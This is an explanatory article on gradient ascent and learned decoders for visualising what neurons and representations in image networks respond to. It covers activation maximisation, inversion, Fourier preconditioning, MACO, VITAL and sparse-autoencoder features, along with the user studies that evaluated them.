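# Gradient ascent and learned decoders as ways to find the inputs behind a neuron or representation

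## Two targets and two ways of finding an input

Gradient ascent on the input and learned decoders are two families of methods for constructing an input, usually an image, that produces a chosen activity inside an artificial neural network. Researchers use them to find out what the network's internal parts respond to. A trained network computes many intermediate numbers that have no labels, and an image that reliably produces one of these numbers can serve as its label. Most of the evidence comes from networks that classify or encode photographs.

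### Units and representations

An image network consists of layers, each of which takes in the numbers from the layer below and computes new ones, called activations. A neuron is a single entry among these activations. Convolutional networks apply the same small filter at every place in the image, and the results of one filter across all places form a channel. A *unit* is any single quantity of this kind that someone wants to explain, including a class score at the top of a classifier. A *representation* is the whole vector of activations that a layer produces for one input. CaffeNet, a version of the classifier AlexNet, takes in images of 227 by 227 pixels with three colour values each, or about 155,000 numbers, and one of its later layers has 4,096 neurons.

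Neurons can be awkward things to explain. Chris Olah and colleagues, in *Feature Visualization* (2017), show a neuron in the image classifier GoogLeNet that responds to two types of animal face and also to car bodies. The usual account of such mixtures is superposition, meaning that a network spreads many concepts over the same neurons, so that each neuron takes part in several. A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to pull them apart. It is a second network, trained to rebuild the first network's activations $h$ from a few active parts:

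$$\hat{h} = b + \sum_j f_j(h)\, n_j$$

Each $n_j$ is a fixed direction in activation space (the space with one axis per neuron), $b$ is a constant offset, and only a few of the coefficients $f_j$ are nonzero for any given input. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) applies this decomposition to CLIP, a widely used image encoder. The direction $n_j$ is a *sparse-autoencoder feature* and $f_j$ is its activation. For finding inputs, a feature is like any other unit, because its activation is also a single number that depends on the image.

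### Real images as the baseline

The obvious way to learn what a unit responds to is to run a large collection of images through the network and look at the ones that activate it most. These *dataset examples* are a strong baseline for every method of synthesis. They are real pictures, and a researcher can also look at images that activate the unit only moderately. This shows a range of responses, whereas optimisation usually produces one extreme case.

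Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) list several limits of using real images in their survey, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*. The network's training images may be unavailable. The most informative image may not be in any collection, because the space of possible images is vast. A real image also does not show which of its parts matters. If a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, it could be responding to the bird or to the branch. Looking at only the top nine images, as is common, may reveal just one of several things that activate the unit. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) add that when researchers select images by an activation threshold, many of the images sit just above it. A small change in the threshold can replace these images with others and make the unit appear to mean something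 else.

An image built from scratch can help separate the bird from the branch. If only the bird raises the activation, nothing in a search that follows the activation favours adding a branch. Olah and colleagues argue that optimisation separates what causes a unit to respond from what merely accompanies the cause. They still use dataset examples, however. One of their optimised images suggested that a unit responded to the tops of dogs' heads, but a more varied set of optimised images pointed to fur texture. The dataset examples, which included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur, broadly confirmed the second interpretation.

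### The gradient with respect to the input

There are far too many possible images to try at random, so the search needs a direction. The gradient of a unit's activation $a$ with respect to the input $x$ supplies one. It is a list with one entry per pixel value, and each entry gives the rate at which the activation would rise if that value rose slightly. Backpropagation, the algorithm behind the training of neural networks, computes the whole list in one backward pass. In training, the images stay fixed and the gradient adjusts the network's weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the image moves:

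$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon\, \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small step size. Starting from random noise and repeating the step many times gives gradient ascent on the input.

### Many inputs, one representation

If a toy network takes two pixels and its only layer outputs their sum, an output of 4 could come from 2 and 2, 3 and 1, or 0 and 4. Each pair is a *preimage* of 4, and the output alone doesn't show which pair produced it. Real networks also give many inputs the same representation. A layer of 4,096 numbers cannot distinguish all the images that 155,000 numbers can describe, and training a classifier rewards *invariance*, which means giving the same answer whether the dog stands on the left or the right, in sun or in shade. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, studied the set of images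 that share a representation because it shows what information a layer has lost. They printed four reconstructions of one photograph, all from the 1,000 numbers at the last layer of a classifier.

Some preimages look nothing like the original. Feather and colleagues (2023) made "model metamers", images optimised to match the activations of a reference image at a chosen layer. Metamers for deep layers resembled noise, and people classified them with near-chance accuracy, according to *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025).

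So every method needs some way of choosing among preimages. The *prior* is whatever makes some inputs count as more plausible than others. It may be a hand-written penalty on speckled images or a generative model trained on photographs, or it may be implicit in a decoder's weights. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a network to rebuild colour photographs from an older, hand-designed image description computed in greyscale. The network often got the colours of grass, trees and sky right, and since its input contained no colour, these came from the prior.

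This is convenient, but a viewer who sees green grass cannot tell whether the representation or the prior supplied it. Olah and colleagues arrange the options on a spectrum by the strength of the prior. With no prior, the search produces noise. Dataset examples are the strongest prior, and the closer a method comes to them, the greater the risk that misleading correlations return.

### The grid

Two choices define a method: its target and its procedure. The target is either a single number to maximise or a whole vector to match. The procedure is either a new search for every input or a decoder trained once. The two choices are separate, and all four combinations exist, but they are easy to conflate because the best-known gradient method maximises a number and the best-known decoder matches a vector.

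*Activation maximisation* runs a fresh search for the input that maximises $a(x) - R(x)$, where $a(x)$ is the single number being targeted and $R$ is a penalty that expresses the prior. The name comes from *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009), and many later authors call the method feature visualisation.

*Inversion* aims at a whole vector. Mahendran and Vedaldi perform it as a fresh search. Given a target representation $\Phi_0$, they use gradient descent to find an image $x$ that minimises

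$$\frac{\lVert \Phi(x) - \Phi_0 \rVert^2}{\lVert \Phi_0 \rVert^2}$$

plus penalties on unnatural images. Their paper is also the clearest demonstration that the target is a separate choice. The same algorithm, with nearly the same settings, performs activation maximisation once the distance gives way to the negative inner product $-\langle \Phi(x), \Phi_0 \rangle$ and $\Phi_0$ has a 1 in the place of the chosen unit and 0 everywhere else. There is even an intermediate case, which they call caricaturisation. There $\Phi_0$ holds the positive activations of a real image, and the search exaggerates whatever that image already excites.

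Dosovitskiy and Brox use a trained decoder to match the whole vector. They ran the ImageNet photographs through AlexNet and trained a second network to predict each photograph from its representation with the smallest squared error, so its output is an average over the preimages. Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues use reconstruction in *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) to rank current vision encoders by how much image information their representations retain.

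Training a decoder for a single number is the least familiar combination. In *Network Inversion of Convolutional Neural Nets*, Suhail and Sethi (2024) trained a generator to produce images that a given classifier assigns to a requested class. With classification error alone, the generator produced only a narrow set of images, so they added a term that penalises images for having similar representations inside the classifier. The generator is a decoder in a loose sense, because its training signal comes from the classifier and not from pairs of images and representations. The tests covered only small-image datasets such as handwritten digits.

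In *Structured Visual Landscape*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead train an autoencoder to compress CLIP's representation of each image into a short code, so that images which strongly excite the chosen unit have codes near one fixed point. Moving any image's code towards that point and passing the result to an image generator produces an image that strongly excites the unit, without a separate search for each image. They mainly study the human visual cortex, and they demonstrate the method on only a handful of units in artificial networks.

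| | Fresh search for every input | Decoder trained once |
|---|---|---|
| One number, made large | Activation maximisation (Erhan and colleagues) | Generator trained against a classifier (Suhail and Sethi) |
| Whole vector, matched | Inversion by gradient descent (Mahendran and Vedaldi) | Network trained to predict the image (Dosovitskiy and Brox) |

In the toy network, the answer depends on the procedure. A gradient search for a sum of 4 ends at (2, 2) from a start of (0, 0), and at (3.5, 0.5) from a start of (3, 0). A decoder trained on pictures whose left pixel is always three times as bright as the right returns (3, 1) every time. All three answers are correct preimages. Maximisation has no answer here because the sum can grow without limit, which is one reason Erhan and colleagues held the overall magnitude of the input fixed.

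Methods' names do not always match their place in the grid. *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model* (Shirahama, Yamashita and colleagues, 2025) presents a "decoder" that involves no training of its own. It steers an existing image generator, step by step, towards an image with the requested representation, so it belongs with the methods that run a new search for each target, and its target is a whole vector.

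### Fidelity, cost and interpretability

Three criteria are useful for comparing these methods. The first, *fidelity*, has two senses, and an image can do well in one and badly in the other. In the narrow sense, an image is faithful if it activates the unit or has the requested representation. A *re-encoding check* tests this by passing the synthesised image back through the network and measuring the result. A gradient search does this at every step, but a decoder's forward pass does not include the check, so its images have to be checked separately. When Shirahama and colleagues tested an existing trained decoder on the classifier ResNet-50, its images looked plausible but their representations were far from the requested ones.

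In the wider sense, a faithful image shows what activates the unit on ordinary inputs. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues includes an image made by gradient ascent without a prior. CaffeNet classifies it as a bell pepper, but people see high-frequency noise. The image passes the re-encoding check, but it doesn't show people what the network detects in photographs of peppers.

A method's *requirements* include the computation for each image, any training beforehand, and access to the network's gradients or to suitable data. Dosovitskiy and Brox say their decoder takes roughly 5 milliseconds per image, compared with a reported 6 seconds for Mahendran and Vedaldi's search. But they had to train a separate decoder for each layer, with 15 to 60 passes through the training images, so the decoder saves computation overall only if one wants enough images.

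*Interpretability to people* means that someone looking at the image can say what the unit responds to. Zhou and colleagues distinguish this from realism. They also say it is in tension with fidelity, because optimizing for activation alone drives images towards noise, while optimizing for naturalness alone yields generic pictures that have little to do with the unit. Their method uses closeness to natural photographs as a proxy for interpretability, which they concede can hide evidence that the model uses but that does not look natural.

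### Early history

Gradient search for inputs is nearly as old as the use of backpropagation in training. Williams (1986), in *Inverting A Connectionist Network Mapping By Back-Propagation of Error*, pointed out that any two of a network's input, weights and output can be used to solve for the third, and that backpropagation can solve for the input as well as the weights. He trained a tiny text-to-speech network on seven words, including "can", "car" and "war", and ran it backwards to spell words from their sounds. A vowel sound alone left the spelling ambiguous, but the consonant after it resolved the ambiguity in every sequence he tried. Williams noted that such problems are generally underdetermined. Linden and Kindermann (1989) arrived at the method independently in *Inversion of multilayer nets*, reported that the result depends on the starting point, and proposed using the method to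 examine what networks detect. Twenty years later, Erhan and colleagues applied it to individual hidden units in deep networks they had trained on handwritten digits and small patches of natural images. They started from nine random images per unit and were surprised that most led to roughly the same pattern. One of their networks could also generate images, so they tried a second method, holding a single unit on while the network produced samples. The samples and their averages tended to look like training examples, whereas the maximised images looked more like parts of images. Erhan and colleagues suspected that the parts represented the unit more accurately, since every other unit in the network had also influenced the samples.

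## Gradient ascent on the input

Gradient ascent on the input needs only a trained network and a short loop:

1. Fill an image with random noise.
2. Run the image forward through the network and compute the objective, a single number such as one neuron's activation.
3. Backpropagate from the objective to the pixels to get the gradient.
4. Add a small multiple of this gradient to the image.
5. Return to step 2, and stop once the objective reaches a chosen level or after a fixed number of steps.

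Gradient ascent usually starts from noise, but not always. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) started from the average of the training images when they applied the method to a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

### Choosing the objective

Any number that depends smoothly on the activations can serve as the objective. If $a_{u,v,k}$ is the activation of channel $k$ at position $(u,v)$ in some layer, the common choices are these:

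| Target | Quantity to maximise |
|---|---|
| One neuron | $a_{u,v,k}$ |
| One channel | $\sum_{u,v} a_{u,v,k}$ |
| A whole layer (the "DeepDream" objective) | $\sum_{u,v,k} a_{u,v,k}^2$ |
| A class, by its score | $S_c$ |
| A class, by its probability | $P_c$ |

A single neuron responds to one region of the image, so its preferred pattern appears only there. The channel objective rewards the same pattern at every position, so the resulting image tends to repeat it. Olah and colleagues used this objective for most of the images in *Feature Visualization*.

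For a class there are two candidates, because a classifier computes a raw score $S_c$ for each class (also called a logit) and then converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

The probability looks like the natural choice, but it usually gives worse images. Simonyan and colleagues explain that a search can raise $P_c$ by lowering the scores of other classes. Suppose there are only two classes, with scores of 2 and 0, so that the first has a probability of 0.88. Raising its score to 4 brings the probability to 0.98, but so does lowering the other score to −2, which adds nothing to the image that belongs to the first class. The gradient of the log-probability contains both routes:

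$$\frac{\partial \log P_c}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} - \sum_j P_j \frac{\partial S_j}{\partial x}$$

The last term moves the image away from whichever classes currently have high probability. Simonyan and colleagues tried maximising $P_c$ and got less distinct images, which they took as support for their explanation.

*Feature Visualization* offers a rival explanation: the softmax function makes the optimisation harder. Optimising through the logarithm of the summed exponentials avoids the numerical difficulty, and has helped in work on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. Olah and colleagues found that it worked no better here than optimising the raw probabilities, which is some evidence against the rival explanation.

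Raw scores have a drawback too, since the resulting image may not show what is distinctive about the unit. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an image optimised for the score of "hartebeest" is likely to excite "impala" strongly as well, because the two antelopes look alike, and the impala score can even end up higher. Optimising the probability instead would penalise this overlap. Olah and colleagues report that probabilities work well as an objective once a strong generative model constrains the image. Scores are safer with the weak, hand-written priors of this section.

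### Matching a whole representation

The same loop performs inversion if the image moves against the gradient of a distance. To the relative distance between the image's representation and the target $\Phi_0$, Mahendran and Vedaldi add a weight $C$ and two penalties, and minimise

$$C\,\frac{\lVert \Phi(x) - \Phi_0 \rVert^2}{\lVert \Phi_0 \rVert^2} + R_\alpha(x) + R_{TV^\beta}(x)$$

$R_\alpha$ keeps pixel values within a normal range, and $R_{TV^\beta}$ penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. The constant $C$ sets the weight of an exact match relative to a natural appearance. Because every term is scaled to be around 1 for a reasonable image, the other settings can stay the same across layers and networks.

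The range penalty matters even more in activation maximisation because, without it, the search could raise the activation just by increasing contrast if the network has no normalisation layers. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that pixels tended to saturate under a hard limit on their values, so they added a soft penalty as well.

The right value of $C$ depends on the layer's depth. For AlexNet they used 300 in the early layers, where the representation still determines most of the image, and reduced it to 1 for the deepest. With a large enough $C$, the remaining error was 10–20% at every layer. This error is hard to interpret on its own, so they also checked whether AlexNet gave the reconstruction the same label as the original photograph. With a suitable $C$ for each layer, it did so more than 80% of the time in most cases. To test whether the search got stuck in poor solutions, they ran it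 from 24 random starts for each photograph. Except at $C=1$, the error varied by about two percentage points between starts.

### Why unconstrained ascent ends in noise

Tuning the step size doesn't prevent the noise that activation maximisation produces without a prior. According to *Feature Visualization*, a long enough run also brings out some of what the unit detects in ordinary images, but high-frequency patterns dominate. ("High-frequency" here means changing sharply from one pixel to the next.)

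Part of the cause is the way convolutional networks shrink an image. A *strided* convolution does this by moving its filter more than one pixel at a time. If a filter is three pixels wide and moves two pixels at a time, its windows cover pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7, so pixels 3 and 5 each fall into two windows while pixels 2, 4 and 6 fall into one. On the backward pass, a pixel's gradient is the sum of the contributions from all the windows that contain it, so every other pixel receives twice as many contributions as its neighbours. In two dimensions, some pixels receive four times as many as others, and the gradient has a checkerboard pattern. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, trace the pattern to this uneven overlap, which arises whenever the filter's width is not a multiple of its step. AlexNet's first layer has filters 11 pixels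 wide that move 4 pixels at a time, so a pixel away from the borders falls into between four and nine windows.

Max pooling keeps only the largest activation in each small window, so the backward pass sends the whole gradient to that position and none to its neighbours. Odena and colleagues believe this causes the disorganised noise that appears alongside the checkerboards.

The gradient correctly reflects that the network's output is more sensitive to some pixels than to others, for reasons unrelated to the image's content. Noise on the sensitive pixels does raise the activation. Odena and colleagues suggest that this uneven sensitivity may worsen adversarial examples, though they did not test this. Olah and colleagues also think the patterns and adversarial examples are closely related, but say that they do not fully understand why the patterns form.

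### Penalising sharp changes

The most direct remedy is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels. *Total variation* adds them up over the whole image:

$$R_{TV^\beta}(x) \propto \sum_{u,v} \left( (x_{u+1,v} - x_{u,v})^2 + (x_{u,v+1} - x_{u,v})^2 \right)^{\beta/2}$$

The exponent $\beta$ sets how steeply the penalty rises with the size of a change between pixels. With $\beta = 1$, the standard version, a jump of 10 between two pixels gets the same penalty as ten steps of 1, so abrupt changes are not discouraged. The search then concentrates them in tiny spots, which Mahendran and Vedaldi saw as isolated spikes in their reconstructions. With $\beta = 2$, the penalty is 100 for the jump and 10 in total for the ten small steps. This removes the spikes but makes the image blurrier.

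Another option is to blur the image slightly at each step. Nguyen and colleagues write the update as

$$x_{t+1} = r(x_t) + \epsilon\, \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

where $r$ is the blurring operation. This has nearly the same effect as a penalty that grows with frequency. Both methods suppress real edges along with the noise, since an edge is also a sharp change. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image while preserving its edges, reduces the damage somewhat.

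People find the penalised images easier to understand. Mahendran and Vedaldi showed 13 people pairs of AlexNet reconstructions of the same photograph, made with no penalty, a weak one or a strong one, and asked which image was more interpretable. At all four layers they tested, some penalty was better than none, and for very deep layers people clearly favoured the strong one. The sample was small and the question subjective, but the penalties were only meant to make images easier to read.

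A smoothness penalty only affects neighbouring pixels, so it cannot give an image a sensible overall layout. Images for "bell pepper" often contain several scattered pieces of pepper instead of one whole pepper. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned only local cues, such as shiny green skin, or that adding another patch of skin may be easier during the search than coordinating distant pixels into one object. We cannot tell which is true from the image alone.

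### Random shifts, scales and rotations

A pattern that excites a unit only when it lines up exactly with the filter grid is unlikely to be what the unit detects in photographs. Shifting the image by a few random pixels before every step, known as *jitter*, therefore removes much of the noise. The checkerboard falls on different pixels each time, and over many steps it partly cancels out. Formally, the search now maximises the average activation over a set $\mathcal{T}$ of random transformations:

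$$\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mathcal{T}}\left[ a(\tau(x)) \right]$$

Each step draws one new transformation, so the run approximates this average without computing it in full. Mahendran and Vedaldi shift the image by up to about a quarter of the layer's stride and report larger and crisper structures, particularly in activation maximisation. The recipe in *Feature Visualization* shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and then shifts it again by up to 8 pixels.

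Random transformations weaken the unit's response. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, using FlexiViT, a vision transformer, which is a network that divides an image into patches and processes them as a sequence. Images made with Olah and colleagues' method reached an average class score of 12.4 without the transformations and 3.2 with them. The transformed versions were closer to real photographs, with a Fréchet inception distance (FID) of 259 instead of 313. FID compares the statistics of a network's internal activations on two sets of images, and lower values mean the sets are more similar. The transformations therefore removed most of the score for a moderate gain in realism, and an image that looks better is often further from the one that maximizes the unit's response.

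### Searching in Fourier space

Olah and colleagues get their largest improvement by changing the coordinates of the search. Any image is a sum of waves, some broad and some fine, and the Fourier transform gives the strength and position of each wave. In natural photographs the broad waves are much stronger. The search can therefore adjust wave coefficients $z$ instead of pixels, with a fixed weight $w$ that amplifies the low frequencies:

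$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(z \odot w)$$

where $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ is the inverse Fourier transform and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry.

Suppose an image has two pixels, and a unit's activation is three times the left pixel plus the right pixel. Ordinary gradient ascent changes the pixels in the ratio 3 to 1, which makes them increasingly different. We can instead describe the image by the pixels' sum (the broad wave) and their difference (the fine one), each scaled to unit length, and give the sum twice the weight of the difference. Gradient ascent on these coordinates changes the pixels in the ratio 9 to 7, so the activation still rises but the image stays much smoother.

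This is called *preconditioning*. It changes which direction is steepest without changing the objective. Because there are many maxima here, it can also change which one the search reaches. *Feature Visualization* uses coordinates in which the statistics of natural images are uncorrelated and equally strong. The Fourier transform achieves this across space, because neighbouring pixels are correlated in the same way everywhere in an image. It doesn't remove the correlations between colour channels, which arise because the red, green and blue values of a pixel usually rise and fall together. Olah and colleagues measure these correlations in the training images and remove them with a separate linear transformation. The full method takes 2,560 steps and uses the random transformations described above.

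It is unclear whether preconditioning is itself a prior. The search continues to improve as the number of steps grows exponentially, so preconditioning may only reach the same images faster. But even without other constraints, the new coordinates reduce high-frequency patterns, so they also seem to affect the outcome. Unlike a penalty, they let fine detail appear if the gradient points towards it consistently enough, which turned out to be a weakness in newer networks.

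### Several different images for one unit

All these remedies still tend to give one image per unit. Nguyen and colleagues note that runs from different random starts often converge to similar results, even for units that respond to several kinds of thing. A *diversity term* addresses this by optimising a batch of images together and penalising them for being alike. Olah and colleagues compare images by their Gram matrices, a tool from artistic style transfer:

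$$G_{ij} = \sum_{u,v} a_{u,v,i}\; a_{u,v,j}$$

Each entry records how strongly two channels are active at the same places. Summing over positions discards the layout, so the matrix describes texture and style. To the ordinary objective they add

$$-\sum_{p} \sum_{q \neq p} \frac{\langle G^{(p)}, G^{(q)} \rangle}{\lVert G^{(p)} \rVert \, \lVert G^{(q)} \rVert}$$

which is highest when the images' Gram matrices point in different directions.

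The diversity term corrected the first reading of the dog-fur unit. The single optimised image had suggested a dog's head because it contained two eyes and only downward-curving edges. With the term added, some images had no eyes and one had edges that curved upwards, so neither detail was necessary. For another unit, the term produced images of several types of ball.

The diversity term can also mislead by introducing details, such as eyes, that have little to do with the unit. The differences between the images may not follow natural categories either. For example, the images for the ball unit did not separate footballs from golf or tennis balls. Sorting real images into clusters and then optimising towards each cluster divides a unit's responses more naturally, but makes the result depend on the available data.

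### Fixing the magnitudes: MACO

Olah and colleagues' recipe worked well on the networks of 2017 but poorly on larger, more recent ones. Fel and colleagues used a vision transformer to make ten images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, averaged the images' frequency spectra, and found much more energy at high frequencies than in photographs. They did not see this in older networks such as VGG, and they suggest that amplifying the low frequencies is not enough in very deep models, no matter how many random transformations are added.

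Their method, MACO (magnitude-constrained optimisation), replaces this preference for low frequencies with a fixed constraint. Each Fourier coefficient has a magnitude $r$, which is the strength of a wave, and a phase $\varphi$, which is its position. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over ImageNet and optimises only the phases:

$$\max_{\varphi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mathcal{T}}\left[ a\!\left(\tau\!\left(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\right)\right) \right]$$

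High-frequency energy cannot build up because the search has no control over it. The number of free parameters halves, and there is no penalty strength to tune. The search optimises phase because experiments in human vision suggest that people recognise objects mainly by phase. A random crop and added random noise are enough as transformations, and a run takes 256 steps.

Fixing the magnitudes does not remove the conflict between activation and realism. When Fel and colleagues left out the crop and the noise, the average class score on FlexiViT rose from about 5 to nearly 12, but FID worsened from 208 to 325. With the crop and noise, MACO was better than the older method on both measures. Across three source networks, six other classifiers also assigned more of MACO's images to the intended class (48–97%, compared with 20–64% for the older method). Other networks would be less likely to recognise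 an image that relied only on the quirks of one network.

Fel and colleagues also ran a study in which participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different part hidden by a square, and chose the copy that would excite a given class unit more. One group had MACO images of the unit, a second had MACO images with a mask that faded out unimportant regions, a third had images from Olah and colleagues' method, and a control group had none. Each person answered 57 questions, covering 19 classes in each of three networks. The researchers recruited 191 people and analysed answers from 174, excluding 17 who scored significantly below chance.

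MACO without the mask raised the odds of a correct answer to about 2.5 times those of the control group, and to about 1.9 times those of the group with the older images. The older images gave no significant advantage over having no images. The mask made no significant difference. The test used only class units, so it gives no direct evidence about neurons inside the network, which are harder to name. The vision transformer was significantly harder to predict than the two convolutional networks.

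Fel and colleagues acknowledge a risk in fixing the spectrum. If a network relies on an unnatural pattern, an accurate picture of what the unit responds to may need an unnatural spectrum, which MACO cannot produce. Such a picture would also score worse on their measures of realism.

### Matching the statistics of real images: VITAL

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) match the activations of real images instead of maximising the unit's activation. They argue that maximisation itself causes the repetition and strange colours, since a second copy of a dog's eye may raise the activation even though photographs rarely contain such a pattern. Their method collects about 50 real reference images and searches for an image whose activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of the references. For a class unit, the references are random training images of the class.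 For an inner neuron, they are the image patches that activate it most, with at most one from each photograph.

VITAL compares the synthetic image with the references one channel at a time, by sorting the activations. Suppose a channel has four positions, the synthetic image gives activations of 5, 0, 9 and 1, and the references' sorted activations average 0, 1, 2 and 4. VITAL pairs the two sets in order from smallest to largest, so the targets for the four positions are 2, 0, 4 and 1. The loss is the mean squared difference, here 8.5. Because sorting ignores where an activation occurs, the image can arrange its content differently from any photograph. But repeating a pattern too often would increase the loss, because the channel would have too many high values.

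Matching everything in the references would also copy things that only appear alongside the neuron's preferred pattern, such as the grass behind a bird when the neuron responds to the beak. For inner neurons, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by a relevance score. The scores come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from a neuron and divides its activation among the earlier activations that contributed to it. Grass then gets little weight even where the channels for grass are active.

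#### Automatic tests

Görgün and colleagues made three images per ImageNet class with each method. They checked whether the network under study and CLIP, a model that can match images with text labels, classified the images correctly. DeepInversion, an earlier method for class units, raises the class score while matching feature statistics. It does not work on vision transformers.

| Correctly classified | ResNet-50, by itself | ResNet-50, by CLIP | ViT-L-32, by itself | ViT-L-32, by CLIP |
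|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier method | 21.3% | 6.7% | 17.0% | 10.3% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 24.9% | 17.5% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% | not applicable | not applicable |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 89.6% | 56.0% |
| Real photographs | not reported | 69.1% | not reported | 65.8% |

VITAL's advantage is large, but the baselines may be weaker than necessary. Fel and colleagues found that other classifiers recognised 82–97% of MACO's images for a similar network, ResNetV2. That is hard to reconcile with the result here, where the network that MACO's images were meant to excite recognised only 29% of them. The two groups used different image sizes and implementations. Görgün and colleagues also ran the Fourier method with MACO's settings instead of the longer list of transformations that Olah and colleagues designed for it.

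Görgün and colleagues compared how strongly synthetic images and real photographs activated 90 inner neurons in ResNet-50, using the 50 most activating photographs for each neuron. They reported an AUC, the probability that a random synthetic image activates the neuron more than a random one of these photographs. It was 0.56 for VITAL, 0.31 for the Fourier method and 0.26 for MACO. Surprisingly, the Fourier method and MACO usually activated the neurons less than the photographs did, even though both explicitly maximise activation. VITAL, which does not maximise it, roughly matched the photographs. This fits the earlier finding that random transformations and realism constraints remove much of the activation.

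#### User studies

The main user study had 58 volunteers and three parts. In the first, people saw the names of ten classes and rated, from 1 to 5, how well each method's image reflected each class. In the second, they rated how well images for ten inner neurons matched real crops that strongly activated those neurons. In both parts, VITAL's images received about ten times as many ratings of 4 or 5 as the other methods' images. But the second part favours VITAL, because VITAL builds its images to match the statistics of such crops.

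The third part is more informative because people had no hints. Each person described nine class images in their own words, and a text encoder measured how close the descriptions were to the true class names. VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than the other methods'. At the fifth percentile, VITAL scored about 0.5, compared with 0.25 for the others.

A second study, with 42 people, used the hidden-square design to test four class units and nine inner neurons in ResNet-50. For class units, people chose correctly 100% of the time with VITAL or DeepInversion, 93% with MACO and 90% with the Fourier method. For inner neurons, they chose correctly 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the Fourier method. Görgün and colleagues report no control group, which makes these numbers hard to interpret. In a pilot for the MACO study, people who saw no synthetic images were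 still right 83% of the time, because one of the two squares often covered only background. Fel and colleagues therefore changed where they placed the squares.

#### What the reference images contribute

VITAL's images depend heavily on the reference set. Görgün and colleagues tested this by contaminating the 50 references for each class with images from other classes. With 20 wrong images per class, CLIP's accuracy on the generated images fell from 67% to 47%, so the images had clearly changed. But ResNet-50 classified 99.9% of them correctly, so a re-encoding check on the class label would have missed the contamination. VITAL is close to the dataset end of the spectrum from no prior to dataset examples, and it shares some of the risk that an accompanying detail will be mistaken for a cause.

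Relevance scores reduce that risk but make the image somewhat harder to interpret. When Görgün and colleagues applied them to the class "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the image showed little more than the cap. Without the scores, it showed a whole mushroom, which is easier to recognise but includes parts that the classifier hardly uses. Görgün and colleagues describe a trade-off between how easily people can interpret the image and how faithfully it reflects the model.

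Because sorting discards positions, VITAL also has trouble with structure. Its image of a Persian cat has an unrealistic shape, people found its images of an ambulance and a vacuum cleaner hard to interpret, and on ViT-L-32 it failed to produce a recognisable scorpion or water snake. However, it can separate the meanings of a mixed unit by clustering the reference patches and making one image per cluster. For a ResNet-50 channel that responds to both burritos and dogs' bodies, VITAL makes two separate images, while MACO makes a single image that combines them.

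### Sparse-autoencoder features

To maximise a sparse-autoencoder feature, researchers treat the autoencoder's encoder as an extra layer on top of the network and backpropagate through it to the pixels. *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) maximised a feature that was active mainly for golf balls in a ResNet-18 classifier. The image went from noise to faint circles, then to objects with the dimpled texture of a golf ball.

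Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, took 1,000 ImageNet photographs and, for each one, identified the six neurons in the classifier's final representation that contributed most to its prediction. They used MACO to make an image that maximised the sum of the neurons' activations, then did the same with the six most important sparse-autoencoder features. A vision transformer gave the synthetic image the same label as the photograph 11% of the time with neurons and 99% of the time with features. For a second transformer, trained without labels by a method called DINO, the rates were 8% and 89%.

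Convolutional networks showed the opposite pattern. ResNet-50 fell from 92% with neurons to 83% with features, and a DINO-trained ResNet-50 fell from 79% to 48%. Yamauchi and colleagues attribute the difference to transformers mixing several concepts in each neuron, so that a few neurons do not isolate what drove the prediction. The autoencoder separates these concepts, but in convolutional networks there is less to separate, and the enforced sparsity loses some information. Even for the first transformer, the match was mostly limited to the top label. The class scores of the photograph and the synthetic image had a cosine similarity of only 0.44.

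## Decoders trained to invert a layer

Unlike gradient inversion, a learned decoder does most of its work in advance. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained their decoders in 2015 with a simple loop:

1. Freeze the network under study (the encoder).
2. Run a photograph through the encoder and record its representation at the chosen layer.
3. Feed the representation to the decoder, which outputs an image.
4. Add up the squared differences between this image and the photograph, pixel by pixel.
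5. Adjust the decoder's weights to reduce this error, and return to step 2 with new photographs.

The decoder has to turn a compact representation into a large image, so its main component is the *up-convolution*, which reverses the shrinking in a convolutional network. It doubles the height and width of a grid by placing each value in the corner of a two-by-two block of zeros, and an ordinary convolution then fills the gaps from neighbouring values. To invert the last layer of AlexNet, Dosovitskiy and Brox passed its 1,000 class scores through three fully connected layers, arranged the result in a 4 by 4 grid, and doubled the grid five times to get a 128 by 128 pixel colour image.

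Training a decoder only requires running the encoder forwards, so the encoder doesn't need to have gradients. For example, "Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks" inverts local binary patterns, an older image description that records whether each pixel's neighbours are brighter than the pixel itself. A gradient search cannot invert these yes-or-no values, because a slight change to a pixel usually leaves all of them unchanged.

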